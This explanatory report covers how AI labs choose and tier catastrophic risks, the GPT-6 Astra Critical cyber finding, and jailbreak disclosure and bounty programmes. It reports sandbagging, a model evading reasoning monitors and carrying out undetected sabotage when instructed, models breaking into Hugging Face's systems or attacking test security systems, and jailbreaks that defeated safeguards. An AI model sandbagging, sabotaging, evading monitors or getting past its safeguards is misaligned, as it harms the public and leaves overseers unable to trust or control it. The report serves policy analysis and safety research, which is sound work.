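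A numerical estimate of unknown dangers may not mean much. NASA can test a valve thousands of times and calculate how often it will fail, but nobody can count the scenarios missing from a list. Collman and colleagues reply that engineers should publish even a guess and improve it as they learn. They also believe that superintelligent AI built at the current level of understanding would most likely lead to disaster, so they would probably reject any low figure a lab produced. A published guess would at least show where the two sides disagree.

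Since the essay, Anthropic has moved some way towards this by publishing its Risk Reports. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

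## How labs choose and rank catastrophic risks, 2025 to 2026

A lab writes thresholds and runs tests only for the risks it has chosen to plan for, so that choice can matter more than any test result. In April 2025, OpenAI published explicit criteria for choosing these risks, based partly on Meta's, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a risk area a tracked category, the kind it watches most closely, only if the risk is:

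- plausible (there is a causal path from a model's ability to severe harm)
- measurable (tests can closely follow the potential for that harm)
- severe (the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars)
- net new (nobody could do the same thing, on the same scale or at the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021)
- instantaneous or irremediable (people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a practical way to put it right)

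Four of the criteria closely match those in Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Meta's list has no equivalent of the rule that a risk must be measurable.

OpenAI excludes any risk that fails one of the criteria, however serious it looks on the others. It does not rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. Three areas met all the criteria, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
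|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
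| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no real precedent. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

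OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels of its 2023 framework. This was a smaller change than Goldman and Kahn (2025) suggested in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They presented it as a loosening because OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium. But that limit applied to a model's score with its safeguards on, so a dangerous model could already qualify for release if the safeguards lowered its score enough. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, and considers it a mistake to rerun the capability tests on a model with its safeguards on.

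That is probably a better method, but "sufficiently minimize" is harder for an outsider to check than a score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment that mostly prefers the new structure, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models. In version 2, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning a model for its tests mainly for cases where it plans to release the weights.

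Five further areas became research categories, which OpenAI considers potentially severe but not ready for tracking:

- long-range autonomy (carrying out a long attack without human direction)
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation (a model surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources)
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for its research categories and to publish summaries where it could. Some of these categories already affect decisions. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and can also act alone over long periods, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. But no research category has its own threshold that would stop a release.

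### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023, but it removed persuasion from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework without making it a research category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) points instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would therefore stop testing models for persuasion risks before releasing them.

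OpenAI's main reasons were that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole, such as the state laws it was supporting in Florida and California on showing where AI-generated content comes from. The company did not go through the criteria one by one, but persuasion probably failed on severity and speed, since propaganda rarely kills thousands of people at once and usually works over months. OpenAI had been grading models on persuasion for more than a year, so a complete lack of tests can't have been the reason.

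Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is in effect to the severity criterion, because a company that counts only harms to thousands of people at a time will miss harms that ruin lives one by one.

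A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He considered persuasion hard to test before release and much vaguer than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is also often beneficial. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a test that measures only how often a model changes people's minds would count this as a danger.

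This defence works well for ordinary propaganda, because the damage from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether anybody believes them, and a company can observe much of that only after release. It works less well for extreme persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, points to the Critical level for persuasion in the 2023 framework, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Terms of service would be weak protection against such a model, because it might persuade the company's own staff not to enforce them. Nobody has shown that such a model is possible, but the research categories were meant for risks with this kind of uncertainty.

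Google went in the opposite direction five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, some with human participants. These tests may not predict real harm, but their existence weakens the argument that companies have to wait until after release to look for the problem.

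Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that she had a more general worry, that companies might lower a risk's priority just as their models came closer to posing it. Public criteria offer some protection, because critics can check each decision against them. The criteria would offer more if OpenAI published its reasoning on each one.

### Expected deaths and the measurability rule

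A filter can produce a very different list from a ranking by expected harm, as three risks with invented yearly figures show.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Does a test exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | Yes |
| B | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | No |
| C | 20% | 100 | 20 | Yes |

Multiplying chance by deaths ranks B first by a wide margin. If the lab accepts only measurable risks, it excludes B and ranks A first, even though B accounts for 1,000 of the 1,120 expected deaths. OpenAI's severity criterion would also exclude C, because 100 deaths are far fewer than thousands, so the lab would plan only for A.

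A threshold is supposed to determine when a company acts, but without a test nobody can say whether a model has reached it. Staff would have to argue from impressions, probably in the week before a launch, when the company most wants reassurance.

B's rank also depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the true chance is 0.0001%, B causes ten expected deaths a year and belongs at the bottom. A lab should also care about how much harm its work prevents, which may have little to do with the size of the risk. Suppose a year's work would halve A, preventing 50 expected deaths. The same effort on B would have to reduce that risk by 5% to prevent as many, and without a test the lab could hardly tell whether it had succeeded.

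But 5% is not a demanding target, and the estimate of 0.01% could as easily be too low as too high. The bigger problem is that measurability depends partly on what a lab chooses to study. A company that never funds a test of B can keep leaving B off its list because no test exists. This can happen without bad faith, since researchers naturally prefer problems on which they can show progress.

A lab can move a risk out of its tracked categories without doubting its severity. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories because companies cannot fully study the subject without classified information, which makes it hard to know how much a model would help an attacker. It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Of these two reasons, only the physical barriers are a reason to think an attack unlikely.

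Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, could make the model look safer than it is in every tracked category. It is one of the risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure well enough to track. OpenAI has a sensible interim plan to use a better testing method, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability, if it suspects sandbagging.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about risks already on the list. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. But when OpenAI decides whether to add a risk to the list, uncertainty counts against adding it. The measurability rule therefore seems reasonable for deciding which thresholds to write, but much less so for deciding which dangers deserve staff and money. The research categories are meant to cover the dangers that the rule leaves out. They would do so more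 reliably if each had a date by which OpenAI had to produce a test or adopt a precautionary limit, much as Project Zero's deadline prevents a vendor from negotiating forever.

### What a lab may do if a rival is less careful

Under version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements, even for a top-ranked risk, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews OpenAI's safeguards, also considers other companies' models in its ordinary assessments.

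Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards block some legitimate work and achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. A determined attacker will use the competitor's model, while OpenAI's safeguards will still block some legitimate work by biologists and security engineers.

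The clause would let OpenAI lower its own figure to 41% if it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. That judgement could easily be wrong, because some attackers will know of or have access to only one of the models, and the competitor may later improve its safeguards or withdraw its model. A third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with either of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective slows this process, but the clause sets no minimum. Its best feature is the duty to announce a change, because outsiders would at least know about it.

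Anthropic reconsidered the same problem in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Regardless of competitors, Anthropic expects, among other things, to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, a fixed minimum that OpenAI's clause lacks.

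For other decisions, Anthropic relies more on procedure. If it justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that competitors already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. This commitment is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to compromise on safety.

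### How the companies' lists differ

The table lists the risks for which each company has set out thresholds or similar criteria. OpenAI appears twice because in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements. The entries for Meta and xAI describe the 2025 frameworks in METR's comparison and may be out of date.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control or misalignment | Manipulation |
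|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under research | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Named, no tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
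| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All five companies include biological and chemical weapons. These closely fit OpenAI's criteria because the harm is enormous and fast, and specialists can write tests for the steps involved. The companies agree less about risks where the path to harm is longer or harder to observe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the broadest list. It groups weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as misuse, and treats machine-learning research together with misalignment.

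Anthropic's four thresholds are for known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A gap in the table means that no published threshold in that framework commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model gets better at the task. The company may still have other protections. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on societal effects, and OpenAI still investigates influence operations.

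The companies also define a catastrophe differently. OpenAI uses the number of casualties and the economic damage in dollars. Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately gives no figure. For new chemical and biological weapons, though, it specifies events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for these weapons if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

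Anthropic lists misaligned AI as a risk without waiting for a good test for it. The concern is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets. Such a system might, for example, secretly influence how a lab trains its successor or what evidence the lab sees about its safety. The catastrophe could come much later, when the sabotage might be impossible to undo. Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage, rather than meet a fixed test score. The argument should use evidence about what the systems can do, how they behave and how closely people monitor them.

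The method is attractive because a developer can make such an argument about almost any risk. But two developers may have very different ideas of a strong argument, as Anthropic concedes. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which arguments are good enough. Until they do, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide.

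### What European and Californian law added

By 2026 companies were no longer entirely free to choose which catastrophic risks to list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. On 28 May OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses for both the Code and SB 53.

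OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of what it calls systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes manipulation 13 months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its other list of risks. SB 53 has no separate category for manipulation, so the category most likely came from Europe. Its inclusion there had been uncertain. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that the latest draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

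The governance framework also sets a much lower threshold for a serious event than the Preparedness Framework, whose damage threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Risk C in the invented example, with 100 deaths, would count, and so would a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage.

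The lower casualty line has not led to lower capability thresholds for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. For these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model that could help cause 60 deaths in a way the old thresholds did not anticipate might still be in the bottom tier.

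OpenAI added more to its coverage of loss of control. In version 2, it tracked self-improvement but left most other ways of losing control to the research categories. It now has tiers for the whole area, which it defines as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

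| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex projects | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

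OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. Each tier also combines general ability with skill at deception, so it is unclear from the descriptions where a model that is outstanding at one and mediocre at the other would belong.

OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. Legislation has made the company name manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI has kept most of its 2025 position and there is still no test. Naming the risk is some progress, because a regulator can now ask what the monitoring has found, and OpenAI has to include manipulation when it explains how it manages systemic risk.

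OpenAI says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks, sometimes going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise leaves SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents. A company may keep two lists of risks so that it can concentrate on the worst dangers without neglecting its legal duties, but this also makes it easy to take one list more seriously than the other.

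### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI used Critical, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework, for the first time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that threshold.

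OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

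Human experts then directed Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that could run commands on the computer when somebody opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This evidence is impressive but does not exactmatch the wording of the threshold. A model can qualify in two ways. It can find and exploit flaws of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems without human intervention, though OpenAI described success against only a few. It can also carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on the evidence as a whole and did not say which condition Astra had met. The decision burdened OpenAI, so there is less reason to suspect it than if the company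 had used the same latitude to declare a model safe.

OpenAI began the cautious treatment with the August announcement, before it was sure. It isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. Automatic monitors began checking Astra's reasoning and actions during training and testing, and could alert the security team to interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but attributed that pause to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

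It is debatable whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised in 2025, when it said it would stop further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let other work continue, which is consistent with that promise if those controls were the standard. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them within about four weeks, and the published framework contained nothing to compare them with. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August apparently did not appear in time.

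OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and justified the decision by citing its own safeguards rather than a competitor's behaviour. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for such work. Companies and researchers working on defence were to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

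In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why OpenAI needs its further layers, such as classifiers and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock.

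A Critical model could also do damage with no malicious user involved, so OpenAI tested whether Astra would break rules on its own. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Based on these results, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

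OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by telling the model to hide. The description of tier 2 for loss of control includes reliably evading such monitoring, but the overview assigns Astra no tier for that risk.

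## Reporting ways around a model's safeguards, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's team for handling new jailbreaks can respond only to the ones it knows about, and people outside the company find many of them. Some of those people are dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI models to design explosives and plan attacks. Others are researchers who want the company to fix the problem, but they may struggle to find anyone to report it to, or have to promise not to tell anyone else.

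### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

For disclosure purposes, a jailbreak resembles an ordinary software vulnerability in that it defeats a safeguard, attackers may discover it independently, and the company can usually do something about it after a private report. But a single jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Engineers can check which software products share a faulty component, but somebody has to try a jailbreak on each model to see whether it works. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

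Fixes also tend to be partial. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A good software patch removes a flaw without blocking legitimate work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

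The evidence for a jailbreak can be dangerous. A security researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw with harmless code, but proving that a jailbreak extracts instructions for a biological weapon requires obtaining at least some of the instructions and showing them to somebody. If a jailbreak produces sexual images of children, merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance on such cases.

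### The call for a safe harbour

Researchers looking for jailbreaks have to ask a model for things that the company's terms of service forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these terms discouraged useful research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public interest research. Midjourney had done so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

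Researchers also worried that a company could sue them under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law for getting round a technical protection. Several companies already offered a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test a system in good faith. But these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

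Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue a good-faith researcher who followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researcher's account. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

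Researchers could defend their conduct in court, so the company would not have the final say on whether they acted in good faith. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, to prevent companies from admitting only friendly testers. A company that disliked outside approval could instead offer a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. The promises would not protect malicious users, since they would not have followed the disclosure policy. They also would not cover criminal prosecution, which a company cannot rule out.

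The evidence for a deterrent effect came largely from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out anyone who had been too worried to start, so it can't show how common the problem was. They also observed that uncertainty about the consequences gave researchers a reason to study milder problems instead of more dangerous ones. If many did so, outsiders would have done the least work on the worst failures, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

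OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. A workshop later in 2024 led to a 2025 paper with broader proposals, written by Longpre and many of the same colleagues. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. These proposals addressed a further problem, which is that researchers protected by a safe harbour may still have nowhere to send a report.

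### What the companies accept

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for jailbreaks, but only serious ones in biology. In the table, Anthropic's terms for biology jailbreaks date from March and OpenAI's from July. The entries for Anthropic's cyber channel, Google, Meta and xAI are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August account.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Top payment | What the finder may publish |
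|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal ones that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Nothing about the findings, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None | None for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic consents |
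| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | The findings, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Google | None in its vulnerability programme; users can flag answers | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta | None | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
| xAI | None in its bounty programme; an e-mail address takes model issues | None | No terms for jailbreaks |

In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked researchers for one prompt that would get ten dangerous biology questions past ChatGPT agent's safeguards. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed, with applications open for two months. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme continuous, though researchers still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

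OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks somebody's AI agent, if testers can reproduce the hijacking at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's biological programme also runs continuously. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted researchers free access to a system with the same model and classifiers as its most advanced public product, to test with permission. This is close to the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that Anthropic chooses who gets access.

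The companies grade the reports themselves. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI's set challenge seems less open to dispute, because a prompt must get all the questions answered to succeed, but the company decides whether to pay for partial success.

Anthropic's confidentiality terms are also one-sided. A participant may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, while Anthropic may use, share or publish the participant's submissions indefinitely. However, Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publicly disclose flaws in its software.

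The payments do not suggest that the companies consider jailbreaks unimportant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in one of OpenAI's main products normally earns a base payment of up to $30,000. A universal biological jailbreak earns more than that. Exceptional software flaws can earn a base payment of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's two programmes differ more in scope than in pay, since the jailbreak programme accepts only one kind of flaw and the software programme accepts many.

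### The proposal for embargoes and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think current terms protect the labs' reputations more than they protect the public. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI and for government bodies including the EU AI Office. They know the reporting channels well, but people who do this kind of testing would benefit from more paid programmes and public credit.

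In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the address the company gives for model issues. He included redacted evidence that the model had provided clear steps for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at many of the labs, but he says the labs dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

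They want labs to make four changes immediately:

- Non-disclosure agreements should keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected labs.
- Labs should publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
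- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Labs should routinely share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak by a common standard and tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the labs paid into, and release statistics on how long each lab took to fix its models.

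Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks that affect several labs. If a researcher may tell only one of four affected labs, an attacker can use a model from one of the other three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the existing agreements allow a researcher to warn the other labs, even though a warning would not require making the dangerous prompt public. The lab that received the report could pass it on, but it may be reluctant to help its competitors or reveal its own failure.

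More speculatively, they suggest that a lab may not respond because a written record of a danger could help people who later sue the lab to show negligence. This gives labs a motive to ignore reports, but a lab with too few people reading them would also fail to respond.

### Google's objection and the case for secrecy

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google believes that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A software bounty works well when each report describes a separate bug that an engineer can repair. If many jailbreaks come from one general weakness in how models follow instructions, the company could keep paying for new examples without making its models much safer.

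Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide some support for this view. They mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A lab that paid $50,000 for each of 100 such jailbreaks would spend $5 million, and there might be many left to find. However, they say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, though it targeted a single jailbreak method and had the attention of the US government.

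Both claims may be right about different jailbreaks, and Google mainly objects to paying for them one by one. That objection does not justify giving researchers no suitable way to report a serious jailbreak unpaid. Google directs people to the tools in its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe the method used to get an answer, which engineers would need to know. Even if a fix takes years, a company can learn from a report how well its safeguards work now, which it needs to know when deciding whether to release a more capable model.

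There is also a good security argument for keeping jailbreaks confidential. When a company fixes ordinary software, it has to tell users to install the update, and attackers can often work out the flaw from the announcement or the patch. A lab can change the safeguards on its own servers without users doing anything, so publishing the details of a jailbreak protects people much less than publishing a software flaw. It may still help attackers, because a small change to the prompt might defeat the fix and the original prompt might work on another company's model.

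Secrecy also protects the tests. If Anthropic's biological questions became public, attackers would learn what specialists consider worth asking, and participants could prepare answers to those particular questions without finding a more general jailbreak.

These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but much weaker reasons to stop a researcher from revealing, for example, that a lab had a serious jailbreak in March and fixed it in May. That information hardly helps an attacker, but it lets the public compare labs and gives slow labs a reason to fix jailbreaks faster. Schneier thought in 2001 that vendors needed this kind of pressure.

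Strict terms can also drive people away from private reporting, which could make dangerous prompts less secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks prefer to post them on X, where everyone can see them before the company has responded. They also cite Anthropic's earlier warning that somebody might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it.

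### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over a jailbreak led Anthropic to adopt much more open terms for cyber reports. On 9 June it had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls to both models, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

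Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. In Anthropic's view, the method only opened up routine defensive work that its classifiers block. The company sets them to stop many requests that are probably harmless so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through.

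This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, though anyone with access to the same models and the report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

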